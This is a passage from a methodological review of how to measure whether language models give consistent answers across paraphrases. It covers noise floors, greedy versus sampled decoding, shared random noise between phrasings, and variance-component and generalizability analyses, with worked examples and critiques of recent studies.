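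The same subtraction works with similarity scores for free text. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 20 responses to each of 150 prompts (30 queries in five versions each) from 42 models at a temperature of 1. Average similarity was 0.821 among responses to the same original prompt and 0.781 between those responses and responses to its paraphrases. Rewording therefore lowered similarity by only 0.04. But the baseline covers only the original wording, so the 0.04 could be too large or too small if the paraphrases produced more or less varied responses than the original.

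### Counting distinct answers

*Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency* (Ahn and Yin, 2025) distinguishes randomness inconsistency, which appears when a model gets the same prompt several times, from paraphrase inconsistency. It focuses mainly on a third kind, in which models give conflicting answers when asked which options are correct and which are incorrect. To compare the three, Ahn and Yin gave six models mathematics problems with candidate answers and asked for the correct ones. They ran the prompt five times and divided the number of distinct answers by five, then did the same with one answer to each of five paraphrases.

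The paraphrase score includes randomness, because each of the five answers is a random draw. A model that gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% averages 1.83 distinct answers in five repeats, for a score of 0.37. If it has the same distribution under all five paraphrases, its paraphrase score also averages 0.37, even though the wording has no effect.

Subtracting the randomness score from the paraphrase score does not solve the problem, because Ahn and Yin repeated only the original prompt. Suppose a model splits evenly between two answers under the original wording and always gives the first answer under the other four wordings. Its randomness score averages 0.39 and its paraphrase score 0.30, so the difference is negative even though the wording has a large effect. Repeating every paraphrase would reveal that effect.

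Some of the low scores also come from failures to answer. Ahn and Yin report that the open models often returned empty or incomplete outputs, which counted as consistent. They also worded one paraphrase to ask for the "appropriate" options instead of the correct ones, and a model might reasonably treat that as a different request. The two scores show that both kinds of variation exist, but not how much of the second remains once the first is removed.

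### Two large studies without repeats

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) use the term prompt multiplicity for cases where versions of a prompt give similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. They tested 16 models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Their main measure, ambiguity, is the share of questions on which at least two versions of the prompt lead to different choices. On the medical benchmark Med-HALT, Llama 2 13B Chat had an average accuracy of 35% with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point, but its choice changed on 61% of the questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct was about as accurate, but its choice changed on 31%.

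Ganesh and colleagues used paraphrases for only one of the three benchmarks in their main results. For Med-HALT, they shuffled the answer options 20 times, and for TruthfulQA, they shuffled the worked examples in the prompt 50 times. For Wiki-FACTOR, they used ten paraphrases of each question but did not check that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. Llama 3 8B Instruct changed its choice on 42% of the Wiki-FACTOR questions.

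They report no repeats and no noise floor. Their method selects the option to whose text the model assigns the highest length-adjusted probability. This involves no random draw, so only rounding could make repeats differ. They call the unstable answers "randomness", which is misleading because a model whose choice depends on the order of the options may make the same choice every time they appear in that order.

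Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, studied actual rewordings on a larger scale. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks, and gave all six phrasings to 34 models. On average, a model's answer changed across the six phrasings on 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. They also report no repeats and no noise floor. Their method takes the most probable answer token, again without a random draw. In Xin and colleagues' tests of server load, rounding changed the final answer on at most 2.5% of problems, which suggests that numerical noise explains little of the 15% to 30%.

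The average may be too low for models whose answers depend on the question. Six of the 34 models have almost identical accuracy on every benchmark, close to chance, as they would if they always chose the same option number. A model that did this would look perfectly consistent and lower the average. However, any paraphrases that changed the meaning would raise it, and Lunardi and colleagues acknowledge that their paraphrases need more checking.

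Their one piece of evidence for the quality of the paraphrases is that the number of distinct answers rose steadily as they added more phrasings. But that number can never fall when another answer is added, and it would also rise if the paraphrases changed the meaning or if the answers were random draws under a single phrasing. If a model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, asking it the same question twice produces both answers in 42% of experiments, and asking it six times produces both in 88%.

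Ambiguity and the share of paraphrase sets that Faghih and colleagues report as having conflicting results also depend on the number of answers, so none of these figures is directly comparable with a rate of disagreement between two phrasings. If six phrasings produce two different answers, between a third and three fifths of the pairs of phrasings disagree. Lunardi and colleagues' 15% to 30% therefore means that roughly 5% to 18% of pairs disagree.

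## Greedy decoding and sampling in consistency tests

Many studies of paraphrasing avoid sampling noise by using greedy decoding or by taking the model's most probable answer option. Neither method involves a random draw, so a changed answer cannot be due to sampling. But greedy decoding shows only which answer ranks first, and a change in the top answer is a poor measure of how far the answer distribution has moved.

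### A threshold on the answer distribution

If a model answers yes or no with a single token, greedy decoding outputs yes whenever the probability of yes is above 50% and no whenever it is below. With more options, it outputs the most probable one, even if its probability is only 30%.

Suppose that at a temperature (T) of 1, the probability of yes is 55% under one phrasing and 45% under another, a difference of 10 percentage points. At T = 0.2 the probabilities become 73% and 27%, a difference of 46 points. Under greedy decoding the model always answers yes to the first phrasing and no to the second, a difference of 100 points. Now suppose the probabilities at T = 1 are 95% and 55%. This difference of 40 points is four times as large as in the first case, but it shrinks to 27 points at T = 0.2. Greedy decoding gives yes both times, so a greedy test would show perfect consistency.

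The share of questions on which a greedy answer changes after rewording depends heavily on how many questions are close to a tie between yes and no. Suppose a rewording moves the probability of yes by 10 points on every question, up or down at random. If the original probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the greedy answer changes on 10% of questions. If they all lie between 45% and 55%, it changes on half of them, and if none lie between 40% and 60%, it never changes. A model with a low rate of greedy changes may be insensitive to wording, or it may just have few near-ties.

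### When an explanation comes before the answer

For longer answers, the threshold is no longer at 50% of the answer distribution. In the earlier virus example, the model first discusses either reproduction or metabolism, which gives three possible texts: reproduction then "yes" (36%), reproduction then "no" (24%), and metabolism then "no" (40%). Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step without looking ahead, so it produces reproduction then "yes", even though metabolism then "no" is the most probable text and "no" has a total probability of 64%.

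Finding the most probable whole text would not solve the problem either. If one text ending in yes has a probability of 10% and thirty texts ending in no have 3% each, the most probable text ends in yes, but sampling produces a no 90% of the time.

A small rewording can then change the greedy answer without changing the majority answer. If a new phrasing of the virus question lowers the probability of starting with reproduction from 60% to 45%, the probability of yes falls from 36% to 27%. The majority answer is no under both phrasings, but the greedy answer switches from yes to no.

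*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example of an unrepresentative greedy answer. A boy has paid $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents will not sign him up again if the cost per class is more than $10. The question is how many classes he can miss. With greedy decoding, Qwen2-7B-Instruct gave the correct answer, 4, but reached it by subtracting a price of $6 from ten classes. Of 128 sampled answers to the same question, 89% were wrong. The wrong answers printed in the paper include 1, 9, 10 and 16, so 4 may still have been the most common answer. But a greedy test would treat 4 as the model's settled answer, even though the model gave it in only about one in nine samples.

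### The case for each method

Greedy decoding needs one run per phrasing where sampling may need ten or twenty, so the same amount of compute covers more questions. It also gives nearly the same output on every run, and if a product uses greedy decoding, a greedy test measures what its users get. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) asked 15 models whether medical notes contained an error. They chose greedy decoding as their main setting because its outputs are fully reproducible and it separates a model's bias towards one verdict from sampling noise.

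Zhang and Beheshti also ran each of their two prompts with sampling, to check whether the bias depended on the decoding method. The prompts were not equivalent phrasings, because one told the model to prefer "no error" when the evidence was ambiguous. The same two-by-two design would work with equivalent phrasings, but it would need repeated sampled runs. They report 240 runs, one for each combination of model, dataset, prompt and decoding method, and a single sampled run cannot show how much sampled runs vary.

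Sampling shows how probable each answer is, including answers that are never the most probable. It also better reflects how people use models, since de Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025) note in *Waste Not, Want Not* that model providers typically set a default temperature above zero. But a tester needs many runs to estimate the probabilities well.

The choice between greedy decoding and sampling can change the results a great deal. Song and colleagues compared greedy scores with the average of 16 to 128 sampled runs at T = 1 on seven benchmarks, and greedy decoding usually scored higher. Qwen2-7B-Instruct solved 83.5% of a set of school mathematics problems with greedy decoding and 72.0% with sampling. On a coding benchmark, Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 58.5% to 31.8%. Part of the difference arises because greedy decoding gives the same answer every time. If a model gives the correct answer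 in 60% of samples, greedy decoding may always give it. Greedy decoding can also miss a correct answer that appears in 40% of samples, and Llama 3 8B Instruct did slightly better with sampling on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

On one benchmark of technical requests, the Qwen model scored higher than the Llama model with greedy decoding (23.7 to 23.5) but lower with sampling (16.1 to 18.4). All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the gaps between the two methods were already smaller for the strongest of them. GPT-4-Turbo scored 84.5% and 83.8% on the school mathematics problems under the two methods. The sizes of the gaps are therefore out of date, but the threshold still applies to newer models.

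### Whether the remaining variation belongs to the model

Faghih and colleagues used deterministic decoding so that they could attribute any variation to "the model itself". For 13 models on four datasets, they compared each model's result on the original question with its most common result across all phrasings. Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points under paraphrasing. But for Qwen 3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the two results differed on 23% of questions. Accuracy was still the same by either measure, because as many questions went from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

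Attributing the variation to the model is partly correct. If the arithmetic is exactly repeatable and two phrasings get different greedy answers, the wording must have changed the model's probabilities. But this shows little, because almost any change to the input changes the probabilities slightly. The decoding rule also contributes to the observed variation. A model that moves from 50.5% yes to 49.5% yes has no settled view under either phrasing, yet a greedy test would make it look like model B, which strongly favors a different answer under each.

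One of Faghih and colleagues' results may be an example. On a set of short factual questions, Qwen 3 1.7B gave conflicting results on 47% of the paraphrase sets but answered only about 1% of the questions correctly. Most of those conflicts must therefore be between a wrong answer and declining to answer. A model would behave this way if it were almost evenly split between guessing and declining, or if its tendency to guess depended strongly on wording. Greedy answers cannot distinguish these two cases.

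Rounding can also change a model's final answer, though in the server-load tests described earlier it did so on at most 2.5% of school mathematics problems. That is far too little to explain Faghih and colleagues' largest figures, but it is close to the 2.7% of such problems on which GPT-4.1 Mini's result on the original question differed from its majority result. Researchers need to compare effects that small with repeats of the unchanged prompt, even under greedy decoding.

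Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, make a stronger version of the claim. They write that greedy decoding removes sampling noise entirely and that any remaining variance is "structural", a property of the model's internal pathways. Their measure takes k paraphrases of a prompt, generates a greedy response to each and finds the share that match the most common response:

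PC@k = (number of responses in the largest matching group) / k

The average over all prompts is the model's semantic stability. The researchers report that Qwen3-0.6B "agrees with itself only 23.8% of the time", and that the figure rises to 55.9% after they remove 32% of its parameters with a compression method that their company, SparseTech, is developing.

These numbers are hard to interpret. A second table covers 50 prompts of each kind, with ten paraphrases of each prompt. In that table, the uncompressed model scores 29.6% on school mathematics and 44.0% on facts, and no average of the two gives 23.8%. The compressed model scores 31.6% on mathematics and 23.2% on facts, so compression made the factual answers less stable.

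The mathematics figure also conflicts with Faghih and colleagues' finding that a model of the same name and size correctly answered 58% of the phrasings in their sample from the same benchmark. Correct answers to one question all match, so the largest group of matching answers must average at least 58% of the total, about twice the share Flouro and Chadwick report. A different model variant or prompt could explain some of the gap. Flouro and Chadwick's scoring may explain more, because they mention that the uncompressed model's responses varied in format. If they counted "12" and "The answer is 12" as a disagreement, their figure would be far too low for a test of belief.

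The clearest result shows that a model can become more stable by repeating a wrong answer, which makes stability a risky goal. When asked for the largest planet in ten different wordings, the original model gave varying answers, including Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn. The compressed model answered "the largest planet is the sun" to six of the ten.

### An argument against deterministic inference

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that deterministic inference should not be the default. A language model defines a distribution over texts, and a single fixed answer to each prompt discards most of that distribution. They would keep exact repeatability for debugging and similar uses, and otherwise aim for a stable distribution of outputs and stable meaning. The argument is strongest for safety tests. A harmful answer with a probability of 1% may never appear under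 greedy decoding, but 100 samples have a 63% chance of including it at least once.

Joshi and colleagues often treat greedy decoding and deterministic arithmetic as the same thing. The batch-invariant kernels they criticise make a model's scores repeatable, but a tester can still sample from those scores with different seeds. Their argument against relying on one greedy answer is good, but it doesn't justify accepting rounding noise.

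To test their view, they gave 17 models four language-classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. Each task had the original examples and three altered versions: paraphrases, small changes of wording or grammar, and rewrites meant to confuse the model. They divided average accuracy on the altered versions by accuracy on the originals, so a ratio of 1 means the changes did not lower average accuracy. For GPT-4o, the ratio was between 0.75 and 0.84 with greedy decoding and between 0.87 and 0.93 with a majority vote over ten samples at T = 0.7. The vote also gave higher ratios in most other cases, with a few exceptions such as Vicuna-7B on sentiment.

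This experiment compares one answer with a vote of ten, so it cannot show that sampling itself makes a model more robust. It is also unclear why voting helps. If the label is a single token, the majority vote only estimates which label is most probable, and greedy decoding picks that label directly. The difference must come from something else, such as text before the label, the program that extracted the labels, or lower accuracy on the original examples, which would raise the ratio. The results need an independent check, because the reporting also has errors. For Llama 3 8B, Joshi and colleagues give a range of 0.89 to 0.96 but list 0.80 and 0.86 among the values in that range.

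### Sharing the random noise

A tester can also sample at random but use the same random numbers for both phrasings. One way to sample a token is to draw a separate random number from the standard Gumbel distribution for each token in the vocabulary, add it to the logarithm of that token's probability, and pick the token with the highest total. This procedure selects each token with its usual probability, so each answer on its own is an ordinary sample. But if two phrasings give the same probabilities and share random numbers, they always produce the same token.

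de Mijolla and colleagues derive what happens when the probabilities differ. If token k has probability p<sub>k</sub> under one phrasing and q<sub>k</sub> under the other, both draws produce k with probability

p<sub>k</sub>q<sub>k</sub> / (p<sub>k</sub>q<sub>k</sub> + Σ<sub>i≠k</sub> max(p<sub>i</sub>q<sub>k</sub>, q<sub>i</sub>p<sub>k</sub>))

With two possible answers, the formula reduces to the smaller of p<sub>k</sub> and q<sub>k</sub>. Adding the results for yes and no gives the probability that the answers agree, 1 − |p − q|, where p and q are the two probabilities of yes. The answers therefore disagree with probability |p − q|. The table compares this probability with those for independent draws and greedy decoding.

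| Probability of yes under the two phrasings | Disagreement, independent draws | Disagreement, shared noise | Disagreement, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 70% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 55% and 45% | 50.5% | 10% | 100% |
| 95% and 55% | 45.5% | 40% | 0% |
| 80% and 40% | 56% | 40% | 100% |

For one-token yes-or-no answers, the disagreement rate under shared noise therefore measures the total variation distance. Its own noise floor is zero apart from rounding, so a tester should not subtract the ordinary noise floor from it. The hot dog questions, with 80% and 40% yes, have an ordinary noise floor of 40%, and subtracting that from the shared-noise disagreement, which is also 40%, would leave zero. With three or more options, the disagreement can exceed the total variation distance. If the probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20% under one phrasing and 50%, 20% and 30% under the other, the distance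 is 10 points but the answers disagree 14.5% of the time.

Shared noise also makes estimates more precise. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare different models on the same prompts. The average difference between two models' scores stays the same, but if the models tend to succeed and fail together, the variance of the difference falls by twice the covariance of the scores. In the paper's experiments, sharing noise reduced the number of samples needed to reach the same conclusions by up to 75%. The same algebra applies to two phrasings given to one model. With yes probabilities of 55% and 45%, the variance of the difference falls from 0.495 to 0.09 per pair of answers, so the tester needs fewer than a fifth as many pairs.

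Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out that two models share the same noise if they are run with the same seed. To compare phrasings, both answers in a pair would use the same seed, and each new pair would need a different one. The test needs more than one pair, because a single pair of answers to the hot dog questions would still match 60% of the time.

Longer answers are harder to match. If one answer begins "Yes, it is" and the other "Well, yes, it is", the same words fall at different positions and are sampled with different random numbers. De Mijolla and colleagues reduce this problem by recycling the noise. After each token, their method draws a new number only for the token just chosen and carries adjusted versions of the other numbers forward, so the noise tends to favour the same words throughout. They prove that this does not change the probability of any text.

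The test of recycled noise used 300 instructions and a paraphrase of each, and scored how similar the two responses were in meaning. At a temperature of 1, recycled noise raised average similarity from 72.0 to 80.9 for Mistral 7B and from 85.6 to 87.4 for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Getting the same gain without it would require roughly halving the temperature, which would change the answer distributions. Greedy decoding still gave the most similar responses.

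Some of the remaining dissimilarity is a real effect of phrasing, which shared noise should preserve. But a small difference in probabilities can also change one early token and make two long texts diverge, even if both phrasings lead to the same answers equally often. Shared noise cannot separate these causes in long responses, so a tester still has to compare the distributions of final answers.

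## Splitting variance into phrasing and sampling parts

Excess disagreement compares phrasings two at a time. A tester with five or ten phrasings can instead calculate the variance of all the answers and split it into the parts due to phrasing and to sampling noise. With many questions, the same method can also show whether a rewording shifts every answer in the same direction or affects answers differently.

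### The law of total variance

Count each yes as 1 and each no as 0, and let p<sub>j</sub> be the probability of yes under phrasing j. The answers to that phrasing have a variance of p<sub>j</sub>(1 − p<sub>j</sub>), which is 0.25 when the model is evenly split and zero when it always gives the same answer. If Y is an answer to a phrasing picked at random, the law of total variance states that

Var(Y) = Var<sub>j</sub>(p<sub>j</sub>) + E<sub>j</sub>[p<sub>j</sub>(1 − p<sub>j</sub>)]

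The first term is the variance of the phrasing means, which is zero if every phrasing has the same yes rate. The second is the average variance within phrasings, which is sampling noise. The phrasing share is the first term divided by the total variance.

In the hot dog example, the yes rates were 80% and 40%. If those two phrasings are the only ones of interest, each rate is 0.2 away from the average of 0.6, so the variance of the phrasing means is 0.04. The variances within the phrasings are 0.16 and 0.24, which average 0.20. The total is 0.24, so the phrasing share is 0.04/0.24, or 17%. Model A, which answers yes 70% of the time to either virus question, has a phrasing share of zero, and model B has a share of 100%.

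For yes-or-no answers, the total variance depends only on the overall yes rate, and in the hot dog example it equals 0.6 × 0.4. A change of temperature that leaves this rate the same can therefore only move variance between the phrasing and sampling parts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies the same law to correct and incorrect answers, with questions in place of phrasings. In comparisons of models on a code-reasoning benchmark, sampling noise was larger than the differences between questions at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. The share of variance due to phrasing therefore means little unless the tester also reports the temperature.

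Testers commonly score each answer as correct or incorrect, but this hides switches from one wrong answer to another. For multiple-choice questions, they can avoid this by coding each option separately (1 if the model chose it, 0 if not) and adding up the variances.

### Correcting for a finite number of repeats

With R repeats of each phrasing, chance differences inflate the variance of the observed yes rates, just as they inflate the plug-in estimate of excess disagreement. On average, the observed variance is

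σ²<sub>phrasing</sub> + σ²<sub>within</sub> / R

where σ²<sub>phrasing</sub> is the true variance of the phrasing means and σ²<sub>within</sub> is the average variance within phrasings. A common mistake is to treat the whole observed variance as an effect of phrasing. For a model like A, this naive method gives an average phrasing share of about 1/R, which is 10% with ten repeats and 33% with three. The correction is to estimate σ²<sub>within</sub> / R and subtract it.

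Suppose a tester runs five phrasings of a question ten times each and counts 9, 8, 7, 5 and 6 yeses. The rates are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, with an average of 0.7. They differ from the average by 0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.2 and −0.1, and the squared differences add up to 0.10. Since the five phrasings are a sample of the many ways to ask the question, the tester divides by four instead of five, which gives a variance of 0.025. The variance of all 50 answers is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the naive phrasing share is 0.025 / 0.21, or about 12%.

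To correct it, the tester calculates the variance within each phrasing (0.09, 0.16, 0.21, 0.25 and 0.24) and averages the five values to get 0.19. This average is slightly too low because each variance is measured around a rate calculated from the same ten answers. Multiplying by 10/9 removes the bias and gives 0.2111. Sampling noise therefore accounts for 0.2111 / 10 = 0.0211 of the variance of the rates, leaving 0.025 − 0.0211 = 0.0039 for phrasing. The corrected phrasing share is 0.0039 / (0.0039 + 0.2111), or about 2%.

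Now suppose the counts are 10, 10, 10, 3 and 2. The average is again 0.7, but the rates differ from it by 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, −0.4 and −0.5. The squares add up to 0.68, and dividing by four gives a variance of 0.17. The naive share is therefore 0.17 / 0.21, or about 81%. The variances within the phrasings are 0, 0, 0, 0.21 and 0.16. Their average is 0.074, or 0.0822 after multiplying by 10/9. Subtracting 0.0822 / 10 = 0.0082 from 0.17 leaves a phrasing variance of 0.1618. The corrected share is 0.1618 / (0.1618 + 0.0822), or about 66%.

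Both sets of 50 answers contain 35 yeses. The first set looks much like model A's answers, while in the second, the last two phrasings get mostly noes.

The corrected parts also match the disagreement rates in the earlier sections. For yes-or-no answers, the noise floor is twice the variance within phrasings, and the excess disagreement, averaged over all pairs of phrasings, is twice the corrected phrasing variance. In the second case, answers to different phrasings disagree 48.8% of the time and the noise floor is 16.4%. The excess of 32.4 points is 66% of the disagreement, which equals phrasing's share of the variance.

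Adding questions does not remove the need for the correction, because the error has the same sign on average for every question. Wang shows this with 500 mathematics problems, using 1,000 answers per problem from each of two models as the true values. With five answers per problem and no correction, the estimated between-problem variance of the models' score difference was typically off by about 70%, even with 2,000 problems obtained by resampling.

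### Many questions

With many questions, a tester can describe each answer as a sum of deviations from the overall average:

Y<sub>qjr</sub> = μ + a<sub>q</sub> + b<sub>j</sub> + (ab)<sub>qj</sub> + e<sub>qjr</sub>

Here μ is the overall average. The question effect a<sub>q</sub> is high for questions that the model mostly answers yes, and the phrasing effect b<sub>j</sub> is high for phrasings that get more yeses across all questions. The question-by-phrasing interaction (ab)<sub>qj</sub> is what remains of the average for question q under phrasing j after subtracting μ and both effects. The last term, e<sub>qjr</sub>, is the deviation of repeat r from that average, which is sampling noise. If the terms are independent, their variances, called variance components, add up to the total variance.

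This model requires a crossed design, in which every question is asked with the same set of phrasings, such as the templates "Is it true that…?" and "Would you agree that…?" If the tester instead writes separate paraphrases of each question, the design is nested. The third paraphrase of the virus question then does not correspond to the third paraphrase of the hot dog question, so b<sub>j</sub> has no meaning. The model instead has a single term for phrasing within a question, which combines the general phrasing effect and the interaction that a crossed design would separate.

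A general effect of phrasing and an interaction between phrasing and question point to different problems. Suppose a model agrees that a virus is alive 90% of the time under the first template and 50% under the second, and that a hot dog is a sandwich 50% of the time under the first and 90% under the second. Both templates average 70% yes, so comparing their averages would show no effect of phrasing. The interaction is the average for one question under one phrasing, minus the question's average, minus the phrasing's average, plus the overall average. For the virus question under the first template, that is 0.9 − 0.7 − 0.7 + 0.7 = 0.2. It is also 0.2 for the hot dog question under the second template, and −0.2 for the other two combinations. The interaction variance is therefore 0.04, which is all of the variance due to phrasing.

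A large general effect suggests a habit that has little to do with any particular question, such as agreeing more often when the prompt contains the word "agree". The habit still makes answers inconsistent, and under the working definition of belief used here, it counts against a settled belief on any question where it changes the answer from yes to no. But it isn't specific to viruses or hot dogs, and a tester can predict it for a new question. Inconsistent belief about particular questions appears mainly in the interaction, where the effect of a wording depends on what the question is about.

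*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which tests how models cope with typos, extra characters and paraphrases, uses the nested form. Its data could support a crossed analysis, because every question appears under every type of change. Putting quotation marks around the prompt lowered the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 43% to 22% across six multiple-choice benchmarks. Much of that drop is presumably a general effect across questions, but the nested form puts it into the same prompt component as changes that affect only some questions.

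### One repeat per phrasing

With only one answer to each phrasing, a tester can't estimate the variance within phrasings and so can't subtract it. Suppose the tester draws phrasings at random from a large pool and takes one answer to each. In one pool, every phrasing gets yes 70% of the time. In another, 70% of the phrasings always get yes and the rest always get no. Each answer is yes with probability 70% in either case, so the results have the same distribution, and no statistical method can tell which pool they came from.

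In a crossed design with one repeat, a tester can estimate the general phrasing effect by averaging over many questions, but cannot separate the question-by-phrasing interaction from sampling noise, because both appear as unexplained differences in individual answers. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring with one observation per combination of conditions, therefore treats the highest-order interaction as part of the error. The question-by-phrasing interaction is the part of the variance most relevant to belief.

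Romanou and colleagues derive a way to split variance into question, phrasing and run components, but they ran each prompt only once, so they had to drop the run component. Their phrasing component therefore includes any variation between runs, and they describe it as an upper bound on the variance due to phrasing. The bound is close to the true value if the output is nearly deterministic, which they assume but did not measure.

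*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures sampling and phrasing variation in separate runs. For each model and question, it takes the standard deviation of answers across ten seeds with one standard wording, and across 30 variants of tone and persona at a temperature of zero. The phrasing measure needs no correction for random draws. But the two measures come from different decoding settings, so they are not parts of one total variance, and greedy answers can exaggerate or hide a change in the answer distribution. The seed runs also measure noise under only one of the 30 wordings.

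Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They asked 12 models for creative uses of a plastic bottle and collected 100 outputs for each combination of model and prompt at the same settings. The repeated outputs let them separate sampling noise from the interaction, which here is between model and prompt.

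### Treating phrasings as a sample

A tester who studies five phrasings usually wants to know about phrasing in general. Statisticians therefore treat phrasing as a random effect, meaning that they regard the phrasings in the study as a sample from a larger population and estimate the variance in that population. A fixed effect covers only the specific options the tester chose. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats questions and prompt variants as random effects. It treats models and temperatures as fixed effects because researchers usually choose them deliberately.

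Treating phrasings as random makes sense only if they belong to one population, so they must all ask the same thing. Messing requires prompt variants to share the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. In a test of general knowledge, one variant left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of its responses were cut off. The other four variants had average accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and prompt terms made up 2.7% of the variance of the estimated average accuracy. Including the fifth variant and scoring its cut-off responses as wrong would have raised that figure to 70%.

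Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues introduced in 1963, builds on these variance components. It treats each score as one of many that the researcher could have obtained under other conditions, and calls the conditions that vary, such as phrasing and repeat, facets. The main result is a coefficient for how well a set of scores would hold up under other conditions. For a model's yes rates on many questions, with V phrasings and R repeats of each, it is

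Eρ² = σ²<sub>q</sub> / (σ²<sub>q</sub> + σ²<sub>qj</sub>/V + σ²<sub>e</sub>/(VR))

where σ²<sub>q</sub>, σ²<sub>qj</sub> and σ²<sub>e</sub> are the variances of the question effect, the interaction and the repeats. A value near 1 means that another set of phrasings would put the questions in nearly the same order, from those most likely to get a yes to those least likely. A second coefficient, Φ, adds the variance of the general phrasing effect divided by V to the denominator, and suits cases where the yes rates themselves matter and not just their order. Both coefficients depend on the choice of questions. Adding many questions with obvious answers, half of them yes and half no, would raise σ²<sub>q</sub> and make the model look more consistent without any change in its other answers.

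*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) applies the theory to the preferences models report. The study tested eight models on 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or loss of memory, in five prompt formats, with five repeats of each combination. It compares two variance components. The model-by-outcome component is the part of a model's preferences that all formats share, and the three-way interaction of model, format and outcome is the part that changes with the format. The interaction made up 87.6% of the sum of the two. Some of this may come from the task and not the wording, because the formats are far from equivalent. In one, the model chooses between two states of the world, and in another it gives an exchange rate. Researchers can also use the components to predict how many formats or repeats a new study would need. Hung estimates that about 38 formats would raise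 the generalizability coefficient from 0.35 to 0.80.

### Negative and unstable estimates

Like corrected excess disagreement, the corrected phrasing variance can be negative. If one more answer under the fourth phrasing in the first worked case had been yes instead of no, the counts would be 9, 8, 7, 6 and 6. The variance of the rates would then be 0.017, less than the 0.021 expected from sampling noise, so the corrected phrasing variance would be −0.004. If wording had no effect, more than half of such experiments would give a negative estimate.

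Hung sets negative variance estimates to zero and identifies them in the results, because they show that the design could not separate a source of variation from noise and do not prove that the source has no effect. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) keeps negative values while solving for the other components and replaces them with zero only in the reported figures. This is better than replacing them earlier, because the zeros would distort every component calculated from them.

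The estimates are also sensitive in the other direction. If the first phrasing had received ten yeses instead of nine, the corrected share in the first case would have been 9% instead of 2%. To see how large a share noise alone could produce, Hung ran the same analysis on artificial datasets in which prompt format had no effect. The share was 36.5% or higher in 5% of them. The share in the real data, 87.6%, is far above that, but a share of 30% in the same design would have been weak evidence of an effect.

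More repeats reduce this noise, but they do not make up for having few phrasings. In the second worked case, a tester who had written only the first three phrasings would have seen 30 yeses and no variation. Even with unlimited repeats and normally distributed phrasing effects, a 95% confidence interval would run from 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimated variance with five phrasings, and from 0.47 to 3.3 times with ten. The same problem affects any facet with few levels. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated a generalizability coefficient of 0.25 for safety scores from five models, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88.

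Some published intervals leave out the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Haase and colleagues estimate the share of variance in originality that comes from prompts, with a 95% interval only 1.3 percentage points wide. They calculated the interval by resampling outputs within each combination of model and prompt, so it covers the noise in those outputs but not the choice of the ten prompts. Another ten prompts could give a very different share.

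A single unusual level of one factor can also change every share of the variance, because all the shares are divided by the same total. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) analysed how positively models described 20 brands in eight languages. Language accounted for 26.5% of the variance, but only 5.1% without English. Leaving out English also raised the brand share from 1.5% to 2.2%, even though the brand variance itself fell by almost half. Testers should therefore report the variances as well as the shares, and check whether dropping any one phrasing changes the result.

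### ANOVA, restricted maximum likelihood and logistic models

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) estimates the components by calculating a mean square for each source of variation and setting it equal to its expected value. For a crossed design with Q questions, V phrasings and R repeats, these are:

| Mean square | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Repeats | σ²<sub>e</sub> |
| Interaction | σ²<sub>e</sub> + Rσ²<sub>qj</sub> |
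| Phrasings | σ²<sub>e</sub> + Rσ²<sub>qj</sub> + QRσ²<sub>j</sub> |
| Questions | σ²<sub>e</sub> + Rσ²<sub>qj</sub> + VRσ²<sub>q</sub> |

Subtracting the first row from the second and dividing by R gives the interaction variance, and the other components follow similarly. With a single question, this calculation is the finite-repeat correction. In the first worked case, the mean square is 10 × 0.025 = 0.25 for phrasings and 0.2111 for repeats. Their difference divided by ten is again 0.0039.

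Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) finds the variances that make the observed data most probable, after allowing for the averages being estimates too. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which splits up the disagreement between models that scored the same texts, notes that REML and ANOVA give identical results in its balanced design, where every model scored every text. The results can differ when an ANOVA estimate is negative, because REML software normally does not allow values below zero.

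REML is more useful when some answers are missing. Hung's ANOVA could not handle gaps, so the main analysis excluded three of the eight models for returning too few usable answers. REML could have used the answers those models gave. It would not have removed the bias that arises if models decline to answer more often in some formats than in others. Hung found that the share of usable answers ranged from 72% for the exchange-rate format to 92% for another.

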